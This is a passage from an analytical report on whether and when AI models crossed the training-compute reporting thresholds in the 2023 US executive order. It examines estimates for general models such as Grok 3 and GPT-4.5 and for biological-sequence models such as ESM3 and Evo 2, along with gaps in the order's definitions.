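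The estimate's purpose helps to explain why it was so loose. US law requires an agency to analyse how a proposed rule would affect small businesses, unless it certifies that the rule will not significantly affect many of them. BIS gave its estimate to support that certification. It needed to show that the companies were large, so a precise count would have made no difference. A small business could have at most $47 million in annual revenue, or less in some industries. BIS may also have known more than it published. It had sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, and the Defense Production Act generally required it to keep their answers confidential.

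BIS's estimate counted companies over the thresholds at the time of publication but not those planning to cross one within six months, so more companies than it estimated could have had something to report.

BIS expected the number to grow over the next few years, but added that updates to the technical conditions might limit the growth. To do that, Commerce would have to raise the thresholds or narrow the conditions in some other way. With the compute of the largest models doubling every seven months, the general threshold would have to rise about tenfold every two years to stay the same distance ahead of them.

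Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering the threshold instead, because as algorithms improve, a model trained with a given amount of compute becomes more capable and potentially more dangerous. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* allowed for lowering the threshold if algorithms became more efficient, or raising it if society became better at managing the risks. The order did not specify whether Commerce's updates should keep pace with the largest models or keep covering models with the same abilities.

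## Which general models passed 10^26 operations, and when

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the first model publicly known to have passed the general threshold. xAI released it on 17 February 2025, 28 days after Trump revoked the order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released ten days later, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, probably passed the threshold too. These conclusions rest on outside estimates of compute because the developers have not published operation counts.

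The table uses Epoch AI's database as of mid-2026. Where a figure has changed since Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP, the table also gives the earlier figure.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 (earlier 4.6 × 10^26) | Likely | Chips, training time and xAI's comparisons with Grok 2 |
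| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 (earlier 6.4 × 10^25) | Likely | Fits the evidence on chips and time; the earlier figure came from benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | None (earlier 1.5 × 10^26) | Speculative | Comparison with smaller Claude models |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | Scaled up from Grok 3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | Fits the evidence of a smaller base model with more post-training |
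| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | Database entry |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | None | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | None | | |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | None | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | Database entry |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | None | | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | None known | | |
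| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 2026 | None known | | |
| Gemini 4 | Google | 2026 | None known | | |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3 as the first model above 10^26 FLOP in its data. The data cover only public models, so they would miss a larger one that a company kept private. Epoch AI also counts training runs, not products. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. A fine-tuned version of Grok 3 would therefore not count as another crossing, although the order's wording could have covered it.

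### Deriving Grok 3's figure from chips and time

xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus, its cluster in Memphis, which held about 100,000 H100 chips at the time. At the 16-bit peak speed and 40% utilisation, the cluster's real speed would have been:

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The total compute also depends on how long the run lasted. At this speed, Colossus would have needed about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, 102 days to reach 3.5 × 10^26 and 135 days to reach 4.6 × 10^26.

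*Compute-intensive models*, an earlier copy of Epoch AI's database, lists Grok 3's total as 4.6 × 10^26 operations, based partly on training time and partly on xAI's statement that Grok 3 used around 15 times as much compute as Grok 2. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25, and 15 times that is 4.5 × 10^26.

Musk gave a smaller ratio in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, writing that pretraining was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2". That ratio would put Grok 3 at 3.0 × 10^26 operations, or 88 days on Colossus at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's current figure for Grok 3 is about 12 times its figure for Grok 2, which is closer to Musk's ratio than to the earlier one. Musk's ratio covers only pretraining, so post-training could account for some of the difference.

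The ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because Epoch AI estimated Grok 2's compute partly from xAI's own comparisons with Grok 3. The hardware is stronger evidence that Grok 3 crossed the threshold. To stay below 10^26 FLOP, xAI would have had to finish training in under 29 days at 40% utilisation, or under 39 days at 30%. Leading models usually take longer than that. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate, based on an analysis of leaked data, that GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days.

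### GPT-4.5 and estimates from benchmark scores

Epoch AI has raised its figure for GPT-4.5's training compute from 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26 operations, which moves the model from below the threshold to well above it. The two figures are based on different kinds of evidence.

The lower one came from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's method has four steps:

1. Collect scores on standard tests, both for models whose compute is known and for the model in question.
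2. For each test, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the known models' scores to their compute.
3. Read off the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score.
4. Take the median of the results from all the tests.

The models with known training compute must be about as efficient as the model whose compute is being estimated. Better algorithms let a newer model reach the same score with less compute, so comparing it with older models would overestimate its compute. Epoch AI therefore fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they can score higher through computation done after training.

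Epoch AI tested the method by removing models with known training compute from the data one at a time and estimating each from the rest. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was fairly close, at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP against a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the true figure of 1.0 × 10^24. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

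If the current figure for GPT-4.5 is right, the earlier estimate was too low by a factor of 5.9, which is outside that interval. The method suited GPT-4.5 poorly because the model's scores were low for the compute it seems to have used. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-4.5 has 137.6 points and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 has 137.1. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the current figure for GPT-4.5, but an estimate based on scores alone would have given the two models about the same compute. GPT-4.5 was also far larger than any model in the accuracy test, where the largest was Llama 3.1 405B.

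The case for the higher figure starts with hardware. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The evidence included satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the two low ends together give:

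40,000 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The two high ends give 5.6 × 10^26. The current figure of 3.8 × 10^26 would correspond to 100,000 chips running for 111 days.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the company needed more compute than any one of its clusters could supply and had to train across several. In the same remark, which Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*, he spoke of "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, the total would be about 2.1 × 10^26 operations. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow assumes that OpenAI multiplies compute by 100 with each whole version number, so half a version would also be a factor of ten, though this estimate relies only on a naming convention.

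GPT-4.5's prices also suggest that it was a very large model. According to Lockwood, OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input text and ten times as much for output text as it did for its earlier model GPT-4o. The old estimate implies that GPT-4.5 used only 1.7 times GPT-4o's training compute. Price is a loose guide to training compute, since companies can charge what they like, but a gap this wide is hard to explain if the two models were nearly the same size.

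### Which crossings survive the errors

None of the current estimates above 10^26 operations appears to be based on benchmark scores. Dividing them by the errors of the benchmark method is still a useful check, because it shows how much too high each estimate would have to be for the model to have stayed below the threshold.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Divided by 2.2 | Divided by 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
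| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 7.6 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 (withdrawn figure) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

The estimates for Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 would all stay above 10^26 operations even if they were too high by the average error, a factor of 2.2. If they were too high by a factor of 5.0, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 would fall below the threshold and Grok 4 would be exactly at it.

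Grok 3 almost certainly passed 10^26 FLOP, given the number of chips and the minimum plausible length of its training run. Epoch AI's "likely" label is a looser constraint. A figure with that label can be off by a factor of 10, so on the label alone Grok 3 might have used as little as 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI gives each database entry a single label, based on the least certain of the recorded values for compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests.

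Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, at a cost of $490 million. It based this on what is known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. At peak 16-bit speed, those hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a total of 5.0 × 10^26 implies utilisation of 57%, above the usual 30 to 50%. xAI may have done some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, or the two estimates may not match well. Either way, 30% utilisation would still give 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the total would fall below the threshold only if utilisation were under 12%. The number of hours is the weaker assumption, but if xAI used at least as much compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, both models crossed.

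GPT-4.5 very likely crossed the threshold, though this is a little less certain. If the cluster size and training duration were both at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges and utilisation was only 30%, the total would be 9.2 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. All three would have to be low for the model to miss it.

Nobody outside Anthropic has direct evidence of how much compute was used to train Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI reasoned that the company had probably scaled it up from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. The estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP falls within that range, but if it was too high by a factor of 1.5, the true figure would be right at the threshold. Epoch AI's database no longer has a figure for the model, so it should not count as a known crossing.

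OpenAI's Sora Turbo, a video generator released in December 2024, is less likely to have passed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated its compute at between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, with the upper figure as the 90th percentile. This implies roughly a one in ten chance that OpenAI released a model above the threshold before Biden left office.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It was better than GPT-4.5 on most tasks, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. The database figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is about a sixth of the figure for GPT-4.5 and two-thirds of the threshold.

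Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers found that they could use far more post-training compute productively by training models to reason through problems. Tripling post-training compute then improved models at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it required much less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

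Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a hypothetical example in which OpenAI spends $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could produce equal performance from a base model that cost only $20 million, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold reduction in pre-training a rough estimate from limited data, and the size of the effect depends on the test.

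This explains how OpenAI could have made a better model with less compute, but it could also have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 and made an even better one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, each slower and more expensive, and a lot of high-quality training data. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

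Chips were also scarce. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly what GPT-5 would have needed if it had followed the old pattern, would have used at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed the same machines to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You thought that using so many for a single run "would be pretty irresponsible".

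Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may well have taken more compute than developing GPT-4.5. A rule that counted compute for the whole project might have put GPT-5 above GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also raises the possibility of distillation, in which a larger model generated some of the training data for a smaller one. If that happened with GPT-5, its total would depend on how a regulator counted distillation.

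The compute estimate for GPT-5 is labelled speculative, and if it is too low by a factor of 1.5, the model passed the threshold. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 than that it stayed below 10^26 operations.

### Models released since mid-2025

Compute estimates become rare after Grok 4. By mid-2026, Epoch AI had no compute figure for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5. In September 2026, it still described Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There is no established figure for whether Claude Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 passed 10^26 operations. Grok 5 had not yet come out in November 2026.

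It would be surprising if all of these models were below the threshold. Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Lee (2025) found that the largest data center in December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. Since 10^26 FLOP is 4.8 times the estimate for GPT-4, such a data center could reach the threshold in about a week. Epoch AI also predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next flagship model after GPT-5 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had worked out how to do post-training on that scale.

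*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online commentary, suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were the first notably larger models since GPT-4 to use all the other techniques of their time. This inference isn't based on figures from the developers, so it can't settle whether either model passed 10^26 operations.

The known record has clearly fallen behind the trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, says that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest known run had grown at that rate since Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but it stayed at 5 × 10^26. Developers may have done larger runs without revealing enough for anyone to estimate them, or growth may really have slowed for a time. According to Transformer, You said he did not expect a new pre-training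 run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Some people think xAI has already done one, but Transformer considers this dubious.

The evidence on Chinese models is better, and all the models with compute figures are far below the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the threshold. Even if that figure were 10 times too low, the most its confidence label allows, the model would fall just short. Two other models with public weights, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7, used 5.8 × 10^24 and 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The highest figure is 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen3-Max. It is speculative, but it would have to be nearly seven times too low for the model to have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI has no figures for some newer Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

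### Whether any model crossed while the order was in force

A model crosses the threshold during training, and the duty to report covered training that was planned or under way, so the relevant dates are those of training rather than release. The first two models above the threshold were released 28 and 38 days after the order ended, but they could have crossed it while the order was still in force.

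xAI finished pre-training Grok 3 before the revocation. Musk announced that it was complete in early January 2025, about two weeks before Trump took office. Since pre-training accounted for most of the model's compute, Grok 3 had almost certainly passed 10^26 FLOP by then.

The run's start date is partly a guess. If the run used all 100,000 chips without a break at 40% utilisation, totalled 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP and ended in early January, it would have started in late September 2024 and passed 10^26 in late October. With utilisation between 30% and 50%, the crossing falls between late September and early November.

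OpenAI probably crossed the threshold before xAI, even though it released its model later. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run "likely began in May, ended in September" of 2024. At 40% utilisation, reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken 29 days on 100,000 H100s or 73 days on 40,000, so the run would have crossed the threshold between the end of May and the middle of August.

| Model | Training began | Passed 10^26 FLOP | Training finished | Released |
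|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | May 2024 (likely) | Summer 2024 (calculated) | September 2024 (likely) | 27 February 2025 |
| Grok 3 | About September 2024 (calculated) | Autumn 2024 (calculated) | Early January 2025 (pre-training) | 17 February 2025 |

The common claim is true only of released models. At least one developer, and probably two, trained a model past the threshold while the order was in force. The evidence for Grok 3 is stronger because it includes a public statement from the company's owner, whereas Epoch AI inferred the dates for GPT-4.5.

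In September 2024, BIS wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", which seems to have been correct. If Epoch AI's dates are right, though, OpenAI was then finishing a model that had already passed the threshold, which it released five months later.

The biggest gap in this history is the training compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI dates the model's announcement to 11 December 2024 and the release of an experimental version to 5 February 2025, twelve days before Grok 3, but has no compute figure for it. Epoch AI did not try to estimate one from benchmark scores, because Gemini 2.0 Pro was newer than the models it would have used for comparison and the estimate would probably have been too high. If Google used more than 10^26 FLOP, Gemini 2.0 Pro was the first released model above the threshold, rather than Grok 3.

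### The forecast and the outcome

Extending the training compute trend from GPT-4 put the crossing around the end of April 2024, or in July if compute doubled more slowly. The first known model above the threshold was released in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4 and seven to ten months after the projected dates.

As a forecast of how much compute the largest models would use, it was very good. Epoch AI projects growth of 4.6-fold a year. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 23 months at that rate gives:

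(2.1 × 10^25) × 4.6^(23/12) ≈ 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP

This figure lies between Epoch AI's current and earlier estimates for Grok 3. The match partly reflects hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew about Grok 3 when it published the 4.6-fold rate in May 2025. But the rate Henshall reported in 2023, a doubling every six months, fits almost as well. It gives 3.0 × 10^26 for February 2025, within about 15% of the current estimate.

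Both results are possible because developers rarely do record-breaking runs, and the trend is a smooth line through the resulting jumps. GPT-4 set a record in March 2023, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra raised it to roughly 5 × 10^25 in December, close to the trend. No known release went higher for the next 14 months. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, come out at 3.8 × 10^25. No known model had come near the threshold when Grok 3 passed it with about 17 times GPT-4's compute.

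When the largest model comes out long after the trend has passed a threshold, it will also be well above that threshold. The trend, growing 4.6-fold a year, passed 10^26 operations in late March 2024. Grok 3 came out nearly eleven months later, by which time the trend had risen by another factor of 3.9. Grok 3's training compute is currently estimated at 3.5 times the threshold, about what the delay would imply.

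Part of the delay came from building the hardware, because adding a few more chips to GPT-4's cluster would not have been enough. xAI needed about 100,000 H100s in one place, and Tootoonchian explained that OpenAI had to link several clusters together. A company that has built hardware on that scale has little reason to stop training just over 10^26 FLOP.

The forecast looks more accurate when compared with training dates. If GPT-4.5 passed 10^26 FLOP between late May and mid-August 2024, it did so within about three and a half months of the earlier extrapolated date, and possibly on the later one. This comparison is somewhat generous because the extrapolation started from GPT-4's release, months after OpenAI had trained it. If the extrapolation had started from GPT-4's training date, the forecast would still have been too early.

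The agreement also depends on an uncertain starting point. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval for GPT-4 of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With growth of 4.6-fold a year from those limits, the crossing would fall between September 2023 and November 2024, and the largest model of February 2025 would have used between 1.5 and 8.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 3 fits within the second range, but so would a model trained with half or twice as much compute.

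Some of the vaguer forecasts did well. The Foundation for American Innovation had expected that no company would deploy a model above the threshold for at least a year, and Grok 3 came out fifteen and a half months after Biden signed the order. Hammond had suggested that the threshold might not apply to any model until after 2025, which was too cautious by at least ten months. The Metaculus forecasters were right to be confident of a crossing before 2026, although the site had annulled their question before Grok 3 came out.

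The officials who expected the next generation of models to exceed the threshold were partly right. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, the largest models of that generation, both crossed it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same two weeks, took about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a third of the threshold. The model OpenAI released as GPT-5 probably did not cross either, though in 2023 GPT-5 had looked like the obvious candidate. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5. If so, the training run the officials expected to cross the threshold did cross it, but OpenAI released the resulting model as GPT-4.5.

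## The 10^23-operation threshold for biological-sequence models

A biological-sequence model learns from protein, DNA or RNA sequences, which biologists write as strings of letters. A protein is a chain of amino acids, with one letter for each of the 20 common kinds, and DNA uses four letters. Developers often train such a model by hiding letters and having it predict them. With enough sequences, it can learn to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape or the effect of a mutation, or to generate a new protein. Many of these models use the same basic design as chatbots, so the formula of 6 operations per parameter per token also applies to them, usually with one token for each amino acid or DNA letter.

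The threshold was most likely set a thousand times lower than the general one because biological models were small. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey from early 2024, put the training compute of leading models such as Meta's ESM2-15B at 10^22 FLOP or more. A threshold of 10^26 would not have covered any of them.

Officials may also have had a different kind of harm in mind. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024), Halstead argued that chatbots are a concern mostly because they could help novices do what experts already can. Some biological tools could instead help people design pathogens that spread more easily or kill more people than any known today. That is a reason for a lower threshold, but not for 10^23 in particular.

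The lower threshold could also apply to university laboratories, since a well-funded one could afford a training run of that size. At 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours and costs about $140,000, compared with $140 million for a run at the general threshold.

### A Chinese model had already crossed it

xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model with 100 billion parameters, passed the threshold months before Biden signed the order. Researchers from Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, trained it on 768 of Nvidia's A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. They used 1 trillion tokens, so:

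6 × (100 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The hardware provides a rough check on this total. An A100's peak 16-bit speed is 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second, so the chips could have done at most 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP in those 163 days. A total of 6 × 10^23 implies about 18% utilisation, which is low for a large run, but only utilisation under 3% would have kept the model below the threshold. At a steady pace, it would have passed 10^23 in mid-February 2023, more than eight months before the order. The final total may be higher, because the developers wrote in July that they were still training the model.

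xTrimoPGLM-100B had therefore already exceeded the biological threshold, whereas no existing model had exceeded the general one. Officials may have overlooked xTrimoPGLM-100B, or disregarded it because it was Chinese. Without it, the two thresholds look more alike, since 10^23 operations was a little more than was used to train the largest other biological models that Epoch AI had found.

No US developer is publicly known to have had a covered biological model when Biden signed the order. BIS's 2024 proposed rule applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. That seems to exclude Tsinghua and BioMap, at least for work done in China. Meta had used more than 10^23 operations to train Galactica-120B, a language model for science, but biological sequences made up a minority of its data.

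A US company could still have been covered because of a model it was planning. The obvious candidate is EvolutionaryScale, whose team had built ESM2 at Meta. Just under eight months after the order, it released a model trained with more than ten times the threshold number of operations, though it is unclear when the company began planning the training run.

### ESM3, Evo 2 and later models

EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 is the first US biological model known to have crossed the threshold. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) report in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* that training the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That total implies about 2.4 passes through the 771 billion unique training tokens, at 4.5 × 10^23 operations per pass. In its announcement, Biohub's *ESM3*, the developer said it believed this was the most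 compute anyone had applied to a biological model.

The company released the weights of only the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. If that version trained on as many tokens as the largest, it used about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, or 15% of the threshold, and was therefore probably exempt. The largest version was above the threshold, and customers could use it only through the company's servers.

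ESM3 is the clearest case of a biological model that its developer should have reported. EvolutionaryScale reportedly contacted the White House's science office about ESM3 under the order, but the announcement does not confirm this. In it, the company promises to keep people in government informed about its work but does not mention the reporting duty. BIS ran the reporting process, so contacting the White House would not have been enough on its own.

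Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025. The larger of its two versions has 40 billion parameters. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains*, the training data came to more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA. So:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This estimate is approximate because Evo 2's design differs from that of a standard chatbot, but it is consistent with Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which says Evo 2 used about twice as much compute as ESM3. Asimov Press also reports that Arc used 2,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would have passed 10^23 FLOP in a day and a half and finished training in about 33 days. Trump had revoked the order a month before Evo 2's release, so Arc almost certainly crossed the threshold while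 the order was in force.

| Model | Developer | Made public | Training compute (FLOP) | Position under the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica-120B | Meta | 2022 | More than 10^23 | Probably exempt, because biology was a minority of its data |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap and Tsinghua University | July 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | Above the threshold, but its developers were Chinese |
| ESM3 (98 billion parameters) | EvolutionaryScale | June 2024 | 1.07 × 10^24 | Above the threshold and released while the order was in force |
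| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | Arc Institute | February 2025 | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Trained past the threshold before the revocation, released after it |

No later biological model is known to have used more compute than Evo 2. In 2026, Epoch AI published a database of 1,196 AI models in biology, nearly all released since September 2024. It has compute estimates for only a small subset, and the highest are around 10^24 FLOP. Biohub, a non-profit biomedical research organisation, released open protein models in 2026, but they have no established compute figure. Evo 2 used less than 0.5% of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

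### What "primarily" leaves out

The order does not define "primarily" in the phrase "primarily biological sequence data". The natural reading is more than half, but that could be measured in tokens, examples or computation.

Galactica's training data included UniProt and RefSeq, two large sequence databases, but most of it was text. Epoch AI concluded that the model probably did not fall under the lower threshold, which covers only models trained using "primarily biological sequence data". Halstead listed Galactica with xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3 as one of three known models that appeared to exceed the relevant compute threshold. Halstead is right about the number of operations, but Epoch AI's reading fits the order's wording better.

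A much larger general model could be trained on every known protein and still be exempt. Epoch AI estimated that public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences, which come to 1.4 trillion tokens at an average of 200 amino acids each. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP is typically trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the proteins would make up 14% of its data. If every token takes the same computation, training on the proteins would take 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 14 times the biological threshold and more than all of ESM3's training. The model's total would still be far below the general threshold.

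Extra training could exempt a model from the rule. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion protein tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, so the developer has to report it. Adding 1.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text raises the total to 2.5 × 10^23 operations but lowers the biological share of the data to 48%. The additional computing would cost less than $200,000. A company probably wouldn't do this just to avoid a report, but it might mix in text for other reasons, such as letting users give instructions in English.

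Fine-tuning creates a similar gap. Suppose a company takes a text model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and trains it further on protein sequences with another 2 × 10^23. The second stage alone is twice the biological threshold, but only about 5% of the total operations. Since the order's wording favours counting both stages together, the model would probably be exempt.

The word "sequence" also narrows the rule. A model that designs small molecules from a database of chemical compounds would not qualify, however much compute it used. Small-molecule design and protein engineering are the two largest categories in Epoch AI's 2026 database, and together they account for nearly half of the models. ESM3 was also trained on protein structures and descriptions of protein function, but it still seems to qualify because its 3.15 billion sequences far outnumbered its 236 million structures.

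The European Union's rules exclude almost the opposite set of models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. These criteria would cover a chatbot that had also been trained on every known protein. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that they exclude ESM3, because it works with proteins rather than human language.

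In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) proposes that the EU treat protein and DNA sequences as languages, since the guidelines do not explicitly require a human language. This is difficult because the guidelines justify the language criterion by the ability to use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Hopkins' other proposal relies on a clause that admits models of exceptional generality, which raises the question of whether a model can be general if it only does biology.

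### Models with fewer than tens of billions of parameters

ESM3, Evo 2 and xTrimoPGLM-100B all have the "tens of billions of parameters" that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model requires. A smaller biological model could also reach 10^23 operations, with only 1.8 billion parameters if it were trained on Evo 2's 9.3 trillion tokens. Most of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters.

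Such a model was covered if the interim clause, which applies to "any model" above a threshold, prevails over the definition where the two conflict. The case for following the clause is stronger for biological-sequence models, because a strict reading of the definition might exclude all of them and leave the threshold with nothing to cover. A model trained only on DNA, for example, hardly learns from "broad data" or works "across a wide range of contexts".

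A developer could reply that breadth within biology is enough. The threshold would then cover a large model with many biological uses, such as ESM3, but exempt a model with 2 billion parameters. This reading is reasonable and would give every part of the definition some effect. But it would let a developer avoid reporting by training a smaller model on more data, which is a common way to make a model cheaper to run.

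### The separate survey

BIS's September 2024 proposal left the biological threshold to a "separate survey", without giving a date or a reason. It is not publicly known whether BIS issued that survey before the order was revoked four months later. BIS did not announce one, but it can send surveys directly to companies, as it did in January 2024 with companies it had identified as developing potential dual-use foundation models. The proposal did not name those companies, so they may have included biology developers. If neither survey reached EvolutionaryScale or Arc, the biological threshold may not have produced any reports about the two US models known to have crossed it.

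The government had good reason to ask biology developers different questions. Much of the required reporting concerned red-team tests, which Halstead points out are riskier for biological tools. Testers can check whether a chatbot reveals dangerous knowledge that experts already have, but to find out whether a biological tool can design a worse virus, they might have to create a new design and make the virus to see whether it works. Halstead suggests that governments start by reviewing published research for signs of dangerous capabilities, which would require no new experiments.

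### Rapid growth, then a slowdown

In early 2024, Epoch AI reported that the compute used to train biological-sequence models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year for six years. Because the data included many very small models, Epoch removed the smallest 20%, 30% or 40% from each year before fitting the trend. The resulting growth rates ranged from 8.7- to 10.4-fold a year.

Evo 2 was released about 20 months after xTrimoPGLM-100B's reported training period ended in June 2023, and used 3.7 times its 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That works out to 2.2-fold growth a year. The largest model did not reach the general threshold of 10^26 between September and December 2025, as it would have with 8- to 10-fold growth a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the gap between the two growth rates is large.

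In 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov expanded Epoch AI's collection to more than 360 biological models and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, followed by a relative slowdown. Growth had therefore slowed well before the order, and the six-year average in the earlier report combined the fast years with slower ones.

A shortage of raw sequences does not seem to be the cause. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the stock of protein sequences was nearly ten times what the largest training runs had used. Information about what the proteins do is much scarcer, and the main database of experimentally determined structures was growing by only 6.5% a year. By 2026, Epoch AI thought the availability and quality of data limited biological models more than compute did.

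### Compute as a sign of biological risk

Training compute gives some indication of how capable similar models are. Hayes and colleagues trained ESM3 at three sizes and found that the largest, which used the most compute, was better at representing and generating proteins. Its advantage on the hardest design tasks grew after further training on examples of good and bad designs.

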